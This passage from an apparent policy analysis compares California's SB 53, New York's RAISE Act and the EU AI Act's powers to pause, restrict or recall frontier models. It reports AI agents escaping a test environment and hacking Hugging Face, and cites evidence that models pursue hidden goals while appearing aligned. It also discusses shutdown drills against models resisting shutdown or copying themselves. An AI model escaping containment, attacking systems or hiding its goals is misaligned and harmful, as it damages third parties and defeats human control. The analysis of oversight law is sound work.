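In his veto letter, Newsom said a California-only law might well be warranted but had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then set up a working group led by three academics: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group examined SB 1047's weak points and took comments from more than 60 experts.

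The group did not endorse any particular bill. It favoured public disclosure, outside assessment of risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which are the elements of SB 53. It left out SB 1047's most divisive provisions, including the kill switch, as Scott Singer, one of the report's writers, acknowledged at the time. It did not find that an off switch would fail. The group was more alarmed about the danger than Newsom had been, citing new evidence that models could help novices work towards biological weapons and could pursue hidden goals after appearing to accept their developers' aims.

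Senator Scott Wiener followed the group closely when he amended SB 53. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the amendments as an application of the group's "trust, but verify" approach. The bill had until then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It had never contained a shutdown clause, so no committee had to vote to remove one or explain why.

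Committee papers do show the bill getting milder in other respects. In July the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described a version that protected contractors as well as employees, let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, and still left the penalty blank. The committee approved the bill 10–0, and its September analysis records further changes to meet opponents' concerns. The final Act protects only certain employees. Instead of giving the Attorney General power to update the definition, it has the Department of Technology recommend updates to the legislature each year, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) noted on signing. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology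 industry.

Lawmakers also knew that the governor could veto the next bill. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, predicted that legislators would read the group's silence on liability as a sign that a bill containing it would be vetoed, as SB 1047 was. Legislators could have drawn the same inference about shutdown clauses. The software trade association SIIA still called California's milder bill "overly prescriptive", and its vice-president Paul Lekas complained that it was "untethered to measurable standards".

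### A fine for breaking a promise

SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The penalty section lists failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation, along with failing to publish documents, failing to report incidents and making materially misleading statements about risk. If a company publishes a promise to shut down a model under stated conditions and does not do so when those conditions arise, the Attorney General can sue.

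The $1 million at stake is small, equal to 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for the smallest company the heavier duties cover, with revenue just over $500 million. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation, for a model that only just met its threshold, was ten times higher. The Act does not define a single violation, so the Attorney General could try to count each model, or each day, separately. But the penalty section does not expressly allow a judge to order the company to keep its promise, which is the remedy that would matter if the promise was to stop.

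The Attorney General may also be able to seek such an order under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. Courts let plaintiffs base a claim under that law on the breach of a different statute, but nobody has tested this with SB 53.

### The pause promise that Anthropic deleted

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much depends on the company's freedom to rewrite its framework. Suppose that when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer's framework contained a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Continuing to train after they fell behind would have violated the Act, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company deleted the promise in February, section 22757.12 would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the material change. It would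 not need anyone's consent, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. Once the change was in force, the company could lawfully continue training in March in circumstances that would have exposed it to a penalty in January.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pause pledge and took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A statement like the company's argument about less responsible rivals would meet the Act's requirement for a justification.

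*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, which Anthropic published in December 2025, announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's voluntary policy. On that view the pause pledge was never enforceable, and deleting it changed nothing in law. The Attorney General could have disputed this, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever its title. He could also have sued if Anthropic had misled the public about whether it was following the voluntary policy. But the separation points to a further weakness, which is that a company can put the commitments it is sure of keeping in the document the state enforces and leave the expensive ones in another.

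The Act even gives a careful company a reason to promise less, because a developer risks a penalty for breaking a promise to pause only if it has made one. But because frameworks are published, journalists, customers and legislators can compare versions and see when a company has retreated from a promise. A company may prefer keeping an awkward promise to explaining why it removed one. The Anthropic example suggests that this pressure is not strong enough to preserve a promise when a company believes its rivals will not pause.

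Companies can slow down without being legally required to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from ending the delay after a week. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei also proposed legislation that would let the government block models that independent testers find unsafe, and possibly make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

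### New York passes a deployment ban and then removes it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as both houses passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* describes their duty to adopt a safety policy before deployment. Section 1421 went further and forbade them to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, resulting from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model's own criminal conduct.

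The clause closely resembled SB 1047's ban on release. It applied regardless of what the developer had promised in its own safety protocol, so a developer could not have weakened it by rewriting the protocol. It also covered the developer's own use of a model, except use reasonably necessary for development or evaluation. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and a penalty of up to $10 million, or up to $30 million for later violations. The bill did not require developers to build an off switch.

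NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. She signed it in December 2025 under an arrangement common in Albany, in which the legislature agrees to pass amendments in its next session. The amendments of early 2026 replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test, and the duty to publish a framework and comply with it. They removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

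New York's amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. A specialised office may notice more than an Attorney General with many other responsibilities, but the Act gives it no power to halt a model because it is dangerous.

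The argument about deleted promises therefore applies in New York too. A company that publishes one framework for both states can remove a pause commitment from its legal obligations in both with one edit. Under the June 2025 text, the deployment ban would have applied whatever the framework contained.

### A release ban compared with an off switch

A release ban applies while the developer still holds every copy of a model, so it can do much about open weights, while a shutdown capability cannot. A shutdown capability is useful after something has gone wrong with a hosted model, when the company needs to quickly find and stop every running copy, including those on a cloud reseller's machines.

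They also differ in what an inspector can check. A company can demonstrate an off switch in a timed drill. Whether a model poses an unreasonable risk is a forecast, and the Attorney General would have to prove in court that the developer's forecast was bad, probably using the developer's own test results. This is hard to prove without an accident and easier after one, but by then the ban has failed to prevent the harm.

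Still, if a legislature could have only one, a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk would be more useful than a requirement to be able to shut them down. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can already switch it off in most circumstances, but it needs a reason to do so. New York's ban would have given it one, because continuing to offer a model after learning of an unreasonable risk would probably have counted as deploying it.

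### The four test situations

Both laws let a developer keep training a model whose tests show that it gives real help with a biological weapon. SB 53 requires a halt only if the developer's framework promises one, and the test result is not a critical safety incident, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. The Office of Emergency Services might learn of the result from the next quarterly summary, if the company had assessed internal use of the model by then. An employee on the safety team could report it sooner, but the Office could only read the information or pass it on. New York's amended Act gives much the same result. The ban deleted from that Act would have kept the finished model off the market, but it would not have stopped the training, because training and evaluation did not count as deployment.

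If an attacker uses a hosted model to break into a hospital and patients are harmed, SB 53 may not require the developer to report it. The developer may not have lost control of the model, since a human attacker used it, and the harm would count as a catastrophic risk come true only if more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, or damage passed $1 billion. If the model had broken into the hospital on its own, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control that caused injury. The Act does not require the developer to take the model offline in either case. New York's June 2025 bill would have required a report within 72 hours if the attack gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, for example by revealing a critical failure of the developer's controls. The Attorney General could then have asked a judge to stop the deployment.

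Neither statute addresses copies of a model's weights once the developer has released them. Before release, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report and follow its own framework. A developer could accurately disclose a serious risk, release the weights anyway and still comply with SB 53, provided its framework allowed the release. New York's deletion of its ban on release matters most in this situation, because only a ban before release could have worked.

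Neither state can order all developers to stop for six months. Both laws require each company they cover to write a framework, report, and comply with what it wrote. If every large developer put the same pause commitment in its framework, either state's Attorney General could enforce something like a collective halt, one company at a time, until one of them published an amendment.

### California reconsiders the kill switch

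In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newsom, who had vetoed a compulsory off switch two years earlier, responded with an executive order on 18 September. He asked two state agencies how the law could require a switch, whether one was technically feasible and how outsiders could keep verifying that it worked. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) notes that the order did not itself impose a switch.

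The state's case over the attack also depended little on SB 53. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleged that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* quotes him counting 80 known incidents. Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, whose incident reporting rules do not readily cover a break-in that injured nobody. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to install monitoring and secure its test environments. He would need 400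 violations to reach the maximum penalty for one breach of SB 53, but the older law lets him seek an injunction.

Two days later Newsom released the agencies' 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. Its main proposal would let state officials order an immediate halt to a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer would have the first responsibility to contain the problem, and the state would step in only if the developer "cannot or will not" do so, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

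The order would bind the company as soon as officials issued it and would stay in force while a court heard the company's challenge, though the company could ask a judge for a temporary injunction in the meantime. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the state would have had to win in court before anything stopped. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance. The power is similar in structure to a clinical hold, but the threshold for using it is much higher.

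The proposal also revives the shutdown capability in more detail than SB 1047, which required a prompt shutdown but no rehearsals. Developers would work with their cloud providers to prepare containment procedures for halting training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically to check that a model could not resist being shut down or copy its components to other servers.

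The agencies conceded that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, and they treated a complete shutdown as a last resort. The state therefore still cannot shut down models whose weights have been released. Requiring an *imminent* threat also leaves a gap before release. A half-trained model that can help with a biological weapon may be dangerous without posing an imminent threat while it is locked inside a secure data centre, and the state might have to wait to act until somebody was about to release or steal it.

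The power works only if officials get evidence quickly, so the agencies wanted developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours and imminent catastrophic risks within 24. They also proposed that licensed outside verifiers give regulators unredacted findings throughout a model's development. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state might assign the verifiers itself. A staff member at METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

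A separate recommendation comes closer to a class-wide pause. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. The state could impose the cap once automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page calling for an immediate cap, quotes the agencies as writing, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." A cap would restrict only one method of development, so it falls short of the halt in the fourth test situation. But unlike a stop power aimed at a single model, it could be triggered by the effects of a practice across the industry.

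None of this was law by the start of December 2026. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills. Newsom did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the "pacing" of AI development and Senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned an order telling agencies to start preparing for laws that had not yet passed.

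Newsom had little time left to act. The old legislature's session had ended on 30 November, and all its pending bills had died. The new one was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, when Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Chris Micheli, a legislative expert interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), thought a special session before then unlikely. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", so he and the new legislature will probably choose the trigger and decide what happens to the cap.

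## The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model without first persuading a judge. This power is much like the one that California's agencies proposed that November. The Commission's power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages.

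Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk is one of the most capable, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Commission can use Article 93 when a provider neglects these duties or its safeguards prove too weak.

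### From monitoring to evaluation

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Article 89 lets it take the actions it needs to monitor whether they comply. The article also gives downstream providers, the businesses that build their own products on another company's model, a right to complain. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry. The Office also has a tool for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It needs these sources because many of the companies it supervises do most of their work outside Europe.

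A scientific panel of 60 independent experts may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category, according to *Article 90* in the Commission's online edition of the Act. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), so at least 31 experts on a full panel would have to agree. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission can investigate but is not required to.

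The Commission usually begins by asking the provider for documents. Article 91 of the AI Act requires each request to state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers, and the provider must reply.

If the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows an evaluation to investigate the systemic risks of one of the most capable models, in particular after an alert from the panel. The Office must consult the Board first, and it can bring in independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and lets the Commission ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that host it. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging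 so that the provider cannot see what the testers are looking for.

California's SB 53 gives officials no power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can test for itself whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, for example, but only if it has staff who can run the tests and a secure place to keep the model's weights.

### Article 93 and its missing threshold

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lists three measures that the European Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". Under point (a), it can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing summary of its training data. Under point (b), it can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Point (c) lets it ask the provider to restrict the model's availability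 on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model, and states no condition of its own.

Read literally, the article requires more evidence for requesting an extra safeguard than for removing the model from the market. The Commission could request a recall without having evaluated the model, even if the model posed no systemic risk and the provider had only submitted its documentation late. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, so a court would have to find a limit outside the article's wording.

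Point (c) may be a last resort, available only after the Commission has tried compliance or mitigation under the other two points, or shown that neither could work. Recital 164, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives this reading some support. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, it mentions restriction, withdrawal and recall among the means of making providers' obligations enforceable. On this reading, the Commission could not remove a model whose provider had done everything the Act required.

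The alternative is to read the difference in wording as deliberate. The legislature wrote an evidence requirement into point (b) and left it out of point (c). The omission makes sense because a full evaluation takes time. If a model starts giving users workable instructions for a nerve agent, the Commission should not have to appoint experts and wait for their report before it acts.

The choice between these readings matters less for the most capable models, because Article 55 already requires their providers to reduce systemic risks, and a provider that leaves a serious danger in place will usually be in breach. The readings lead to different results when the provider has done its best and no known safeguard works, or when a model below the systemic-risk category turns out to be dangerous. In both cases a regulator would want the power to withdraw a model that breaks no rule.

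Article 93 also gives the Commission no simple way to request better security. Point (a) omits Article 55, which obliges the largest providers to protect their models from theft. If a provider protects its weights poorly, the Commission can evaluate the model and try to use point (b), fine the company, or go straight to point (c).

The principle of proportionality partly makes up for the missing threshold. EU law requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would achieve its aim, and the burden must not be excessive relative to that aim. Withdrawing a model over a missing training summary would almost certainly fail that test, at least until the provider had ignored a request to publish the summary and then a fine. Even if a model posed a serious danger, the Commission would have to explain why restricting it would not be enough. For example, it might be able to limit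 a model with strong hacking capabilities to vetted security companies instead of removing it from the market.

The provider can challenge the decision before the EU courts in Luxembourg within two months. An EU court can annul a withdrawal if the facts are inaccurate, the reasoning is inconsistent or the Commission made an obvious error, but it does not normally redo a technical assessment. In 2002, in a case brought by Pfizer, the lower of the two courts upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that the feed endangered people. The court added that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified the ban. The AI Office would therefore probably need evidence such as test results or incidents, rather than a general fear of advanced AI.

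A court challenge does not automatically suspend the measure. The company would have to ask a judge for a suspension and show that waiting for a ruling would cause it serious and irreparable harm. That might be easy for a start-up with one product, but it would be harder for a company that could sell last year's model in the meantime.

### Dialogue, commitments and the right to be heard

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

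Regulators often prefer to settle, so most cases may end with a commitment from the company. A commitment could also amount to a pause. For example, a company could offer to keep a model off the European market until it had fixed a flaw. If the Commission accepted, its decision would bind the company, which could no longer change its mind by publishing a new framework, as it can in California. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitment or the risks change significantly.

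Enforcing a commitment may still be awkward. The Act's grounds for fining model providers include failing to carry out a requested measure, but not breaking a commitment. The Commission would probably have to reopen the case and fine the provider for the underlying breach.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers already have under the EU's market surveillance regulation of 2019. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it, and give it at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an emergency, the Commission can act at once and hear the provider afterwards. This hearing is a legal right, unlike the talks that the FDA promised before a clinical hold.

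### A request with a fine behind it

The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or denies the Commission access to a model. Because refusal can lead to a fine, the courts would very probably treat the request as a binding act that a provider can challenge.

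The Commission still depends on the provider to comply, because it cannot itself switch off servers outside the EU. It also cannot collect the fine quickly. It must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the evidence, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Customers might see no interruption if the company kept the model running throughout.

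For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a fine of three per cent would be €600 million, possibly less than the company would lose by leaving Europe. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the daily charge that EU regulators use against companies that refuse to comply, but it gives the Commission no express power to impose one on a model provider. The Commission might try to fine the same company again for continued refusal. Open defiance is still unlikely, because the large providers have offices, contracts and other products in the Union.

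Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation adds a faster tool, letting the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. An order can prevent a model from being made available on the market and has no maximum length. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the Act. The power is the closest thing in EU law to the emergency order that California's agencies proposed, though that order would have required evidence of an imminent catastrophe rather than of a breach.

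The Commission's power to order interim measures is open to legal challenge. The implementing regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its basis, one letting the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and the other for proceedings that lead to fines. Neither mentions interim bans. When the EU wanted the Commission to have such powers over online platforms, it put them in the Digital Services Act itself. A company facing an interim order would surely argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature withheld. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently. The draft regulation also provided for interim measures, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The penalty for disobeying an interim order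 is also uncertain, because Article 101 does not list this as a ground for fines. The Commission would have to treat the order as a measure under Article 93 or fine the provider for the original breach.

### Withdrawing an API and recalling a file

The Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product law and defines them only for AI systems. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and a model is the component inside it. *Article 3*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the definitions, defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers (the organisations that use it), take it out of service or disable it.

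Courts would probably adapt "withdraw" and "recall" to models, since otherwise half of Article 93(1)(c) would have no effect. "Restrict" is clearer, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" already covers general-purpose models.

Many businesses use a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. For a physical product such as a toaster, withdrawal removes it from sale and recall brings back units that customers already have. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, so it is unclear whether cutting off existing customers would take a withdrawal or a recall. If every answer from the model counts as a new supply, a withdrawal ends the service for everyone. If a customer's account counts as a product already supplied, a withdrawal only stops new sales, and the Commission would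 need a recall to end the service for existing customers. The Commission could avoid the question by asking the provider to stop answering requests from the Union by a fixed date.

Recalling a popular model would also disable the products that other companies had built on it, which might include a tool that a hospital uses to sort emergency calls. Unlike SB 1047, the AI Act has no clause on critical infrastructure for such cases, so the Commission would have to handle them under the general principle of proportionality, perhaps by giving customers time to move to another model.

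A provider that has released a model's weights can withdraw the model by taking down its own download page. A recall would also cover the copies on other people's machines, but the definition only requires a measure aiming at their return or disablement, so a provider might satisfy it by publishing a notice that asks users to delete their copies. Article 93 lets the Commission address requests only to providers, which ordinarily excludes websites that host someone else's copy and cloud companies that sell access to an open model. The measure also applies only to the EU market, so a developer could withdraw its model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

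### Models that have not reached the market

Under Article 2(8), in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, extends the exclusion to product-oriented research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Together, these provisions leave the Commission with no power to halt the first training run of a new model.

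The Commission should know about the largest training runs, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which is usually clear before training ends. After a model's release, the Commission can examine what the provider did beforehand, since the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers the model's whole life. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything from the first large training run onwards as the life of a single model. A company that continues training a model it already sells may therefore fall outside the AI Act's exclusion for development before release, although nobody has tested this.

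The Commission can also try to keep a finished model off the market, a measure the implementing regulation expressly mentions. An interim ban requires an apparent infringement, but most of a provider's duties begin when it releases the model, which the ban would prevent. The Commission would therefore have to argue that a provider about to release a model without adequate safeguards is already in breach.

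Internal use before release is a harder case. In the memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Pistillo, of the research organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. Pistillo gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. The strongest objection to coverage is that the Act applies to models once a provider has placed them on the market, and a model used only inside the company does not seem to qualify.

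Pistillo's strongest argument that the Act covers models used internally rests on recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Staff almost always use a model through such a system, for example a coding assistant or an agent, and the Act counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because recital 25 keeps other systems inside the Act even when researchers use them.

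Recital 97 also helps the companies by stating that the obligations for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that has its model write the code for its next commercial model could try to claim this exemption, but would have trouble meeting both conditions. If a Californian developer runs the system in California, "own use in the Union" does not fit, and the Commission would have to rely on staff in a European office using the system or its output. Even then, Article 93 refers to restricting a model on the market, which is a poor fit for a company using the model in its own offices.

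The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 raises another problem of scope. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act, which defines it as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI had intended a contained test and could argue that an escape does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission could reply that agents breaking into another company's computers had plainly left the laboratory. The definition suits planned trials with consenting participants and does not clearly support either side.

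### Stricter rules for AI systems

The AI Act treats finished AI systems differently, and in several respects more strictly.

Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. The legislature itself thus set the condition for stopping. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, added systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban applies to systems made for that purpose, and to a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them. According to the recitals, it does not prevent anyone from developing the technical capability. Article 2(8) draws the same line between development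 and release for models.

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate medical devices, to let the person overseeing them interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. The organisation using the system controls the button, and regulators have no access to it. A general-purpose model needs one only if somebody builds the model into a high-risk system. The same amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

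National authorities can remove systems from the market under Article 79. An authority investigates when it has reason to think that a system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. Under Article 82, the authority can also require a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, a case that Article 93 leaves unclear.

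Since the July amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most chatbots that a company runs on its own model, with the powers of a national market surveillance authority. It can ban, withdraw or recall a chatbot, enter business premises in the Union and impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, the penalties would exceed the 3 per cent ceiling on fines for model providers after about 219 days. The Commission may therefore find it easier to take an AI company's chatbot off the European market than the model underneath it. Until the high-risk rules apply, however, it can act on few breaches other than those of the Article 5 bans and the duties to label AI content.

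| | General-purpose model | Chatbot or other system on the provider's own model | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | European Commission | AI Office | National authority |
| Main articles | 93 and 101 | 75 to 75c | 79 and 82 |
| Evidence for withdrawal | None stated beyond "necessary and appropriate" | A breach, with general product-safety powers alongside | A breach; for a compliant high-risk system, a remaining risk allows other measures |
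| Form | Request, or an interim order in an emergency | Order | Order, then a provisional ban |
| Pressure on a company that refuses | Fine of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million | Fine, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day | Fine |

### The Commission's record since August 2026

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to Monday 24 August, while Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers.

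The Commission sent two groups of requests. One went to companies it did not name and covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq reports that the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed that these companies included some of the world's most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, and covered how they complied with copyright rules.

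According to Mätzler, the documents bore the title "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company must reply to a formal decision but not to a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, and a provider that ignored the letter because of its title would risk a fine under Article 101.

The Hugging Face attack brought the Commission's power to stop a model into public discussion. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with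 specific incidents before. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests for information to the agents' escapes and adds that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. The Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the Union.

The unfinished test environments matter because the Commission must evaluate a model before it can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk. Without somewhere to run the evaluation, the Commission would have to depend on outside experts or rely on point (c), which sets no threshold.

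The Commission does not appear to have requested any measure under Article 93 by early December 2026. An American order issued in June 2026 under an older law had already taken a model offline. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, which is too short to conclude that it will never use them, and providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But until the Commission uses its powers, nobody can say how much evidence a withdrawal needs, and a provider negotiating with the AI Office can reasonably doubt that the Commission would act.

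### The four test situations

If a developer discovers partway through training that its model can give real help with a biological weapon, the Commission cannot order the developer to stop training. The Commission may know about the training run through the notification duty, but the developer does not have to report an alarming test result as a serious incident if nobody has been harmed. A developer that has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice has made further commitments about when to proceed. The Commission's own power applies to the finished model, which it could try to keep off the European market, but a developer willing to sell only elsewhere could still finish the run.

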